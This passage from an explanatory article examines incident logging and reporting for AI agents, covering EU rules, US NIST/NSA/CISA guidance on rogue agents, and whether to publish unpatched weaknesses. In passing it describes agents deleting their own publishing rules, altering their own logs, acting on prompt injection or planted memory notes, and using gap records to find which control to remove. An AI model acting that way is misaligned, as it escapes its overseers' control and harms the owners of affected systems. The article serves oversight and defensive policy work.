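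| Possible and actual autonomy | Whether a person could have stopped the message, and whether anyone reviewed it |
| Available and actual tool use | Which tool sent the report, with which recipient |

Together, these entries would connect two sessions that each look harmless alone. Only the platform can supply the link from the note back to the email, so better incident reports depend partly on platform changes.

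EU law requires some logging, but the rules that Pustozerova and colleagues examined do not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Logs must be kept for at least six months, but a slow attack may go unnoticed for longer. Article 73 of the AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, but it does not cover a compromised agent that has not yet caused one of the defined kinds of harm.

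Complete logs may contain private messages and trade secrets, and an attacker might cause an incident to make a company disclose them. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses, and they want storage that resists tampering. Their list of evidence includes the authentication tokens an agent used. A report should identify a token by a fingerprint or reference number, because readers could use a working token to gain access.

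The proposal does not specify which items should be compulsory or how much activity before and after an incident a platform should save. If the incident involves a false note in an agent's memory, the platform may need to save months of activity.

### The US guidance on rogue agents

On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, US government guidance on agents that act outside their instructions. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" because that is what the Trump administration calls AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

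The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. They do ask for records. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the main ones:

- time-stamped logs that resist tampering and are complete enough to reconstruct the agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning
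- actions and tool calls that a control rejected, as far as the investigation needs them
- sandbox and network logs, model weights and the environment in which the agent ran
- the decision to resume work and the remaining risk that the organisation accepted

Public registers contain little about controls that worked, and records of rejected actions would help fill that gap. The guidance asks for a record of remaining risk after an incident. This is similar to the disposition field in Salomon and colleagues' format, which they want completed before an incident.

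The definition of a "control incident" excludes most attacks of the kind the weekly report describes. The agent's action must be uninstructed, and NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed because an adversary directed it. A company following the document closely could therefore decide that such an attack is not a control incident, though it might still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident with its own reporting duties.

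The document also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. A coding agent's action might qualify if the agent deleted its publishing rule without being told to but then published nothing. The ability to delete the rule would not qualify by itself, because no event has occurred.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does ask organisations to notify the owners of compromised systems and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But these steps are voluntary and begin only after the organisation running the agent has noticed the problem, so the owners of other affected systems need their own logs.

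MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse and malfunction. NIST will also examine how logs should record provenance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the workshop behind these plans asked for common report formats and detailed records of deployed agents, identities and outside dependencies. An organisation needs these records to record the scope of a standing gap.

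### Whether to publish gaps without a patch

A list of unfixed weaknesses is useful to attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of flaw reports would be a target, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store the reports. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry could make research on attacks easier to find, and they publish only short excerpts.

An organisation should keep its own gap record private because it identifies machines, credentials and missing controls. It should also keep the record out of any folder that the agent can read, because an agent manipulated by an outsider could use it to find which rule to delete.

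Whether to publish a weakness in a product or report it privately should depend mainly on what operators can do with the information. If they can make a settings file read-only or restrict recipients, a public notice helps them immediately. The notice should name the missing check and the temporary control, but it doesn't need to include a working attack. Attackers can often find a documented design choice without the notice. If operators can do nothing, as with EchoLeak, a private report is better. It should come with a deadline, because a vendor that considers the behavior intended may otherwise never act.

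The other objection is that more registers divide the evidence. Manifold's ledger and the Agent Incident Registry already overlap in subject, and the security company Oso has launched a third, described in *Introducing Agents Gone Rogue*. General AI incident databases cover some of the same events. Kumar and colleagues found that 19% of their 602 candidates were duplicates, so adding up the totals of several registers would count many events more than once.

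A single register would avoid this, but one organisation would then decide what it covers. Several registers can work if they use stable identifiers, link to their sources and publish their decisions about duplicates, as Kumar and colleagues do. FLARE-AI's common format would also help if registers accepted it instead of asking reporters to fill in another form.

The EU's rules for reporting aviation incidents, which Pustozerova and colleagues point to, are a partial model. They combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and protect reporters from punishment. Companies that run agents might disclose more under similar rules, including cases in which a control worked. Regulators would still have to decide which events companies must report, and if that duty depended on harm, it would still not cover a false note that nobody has acted on yet.
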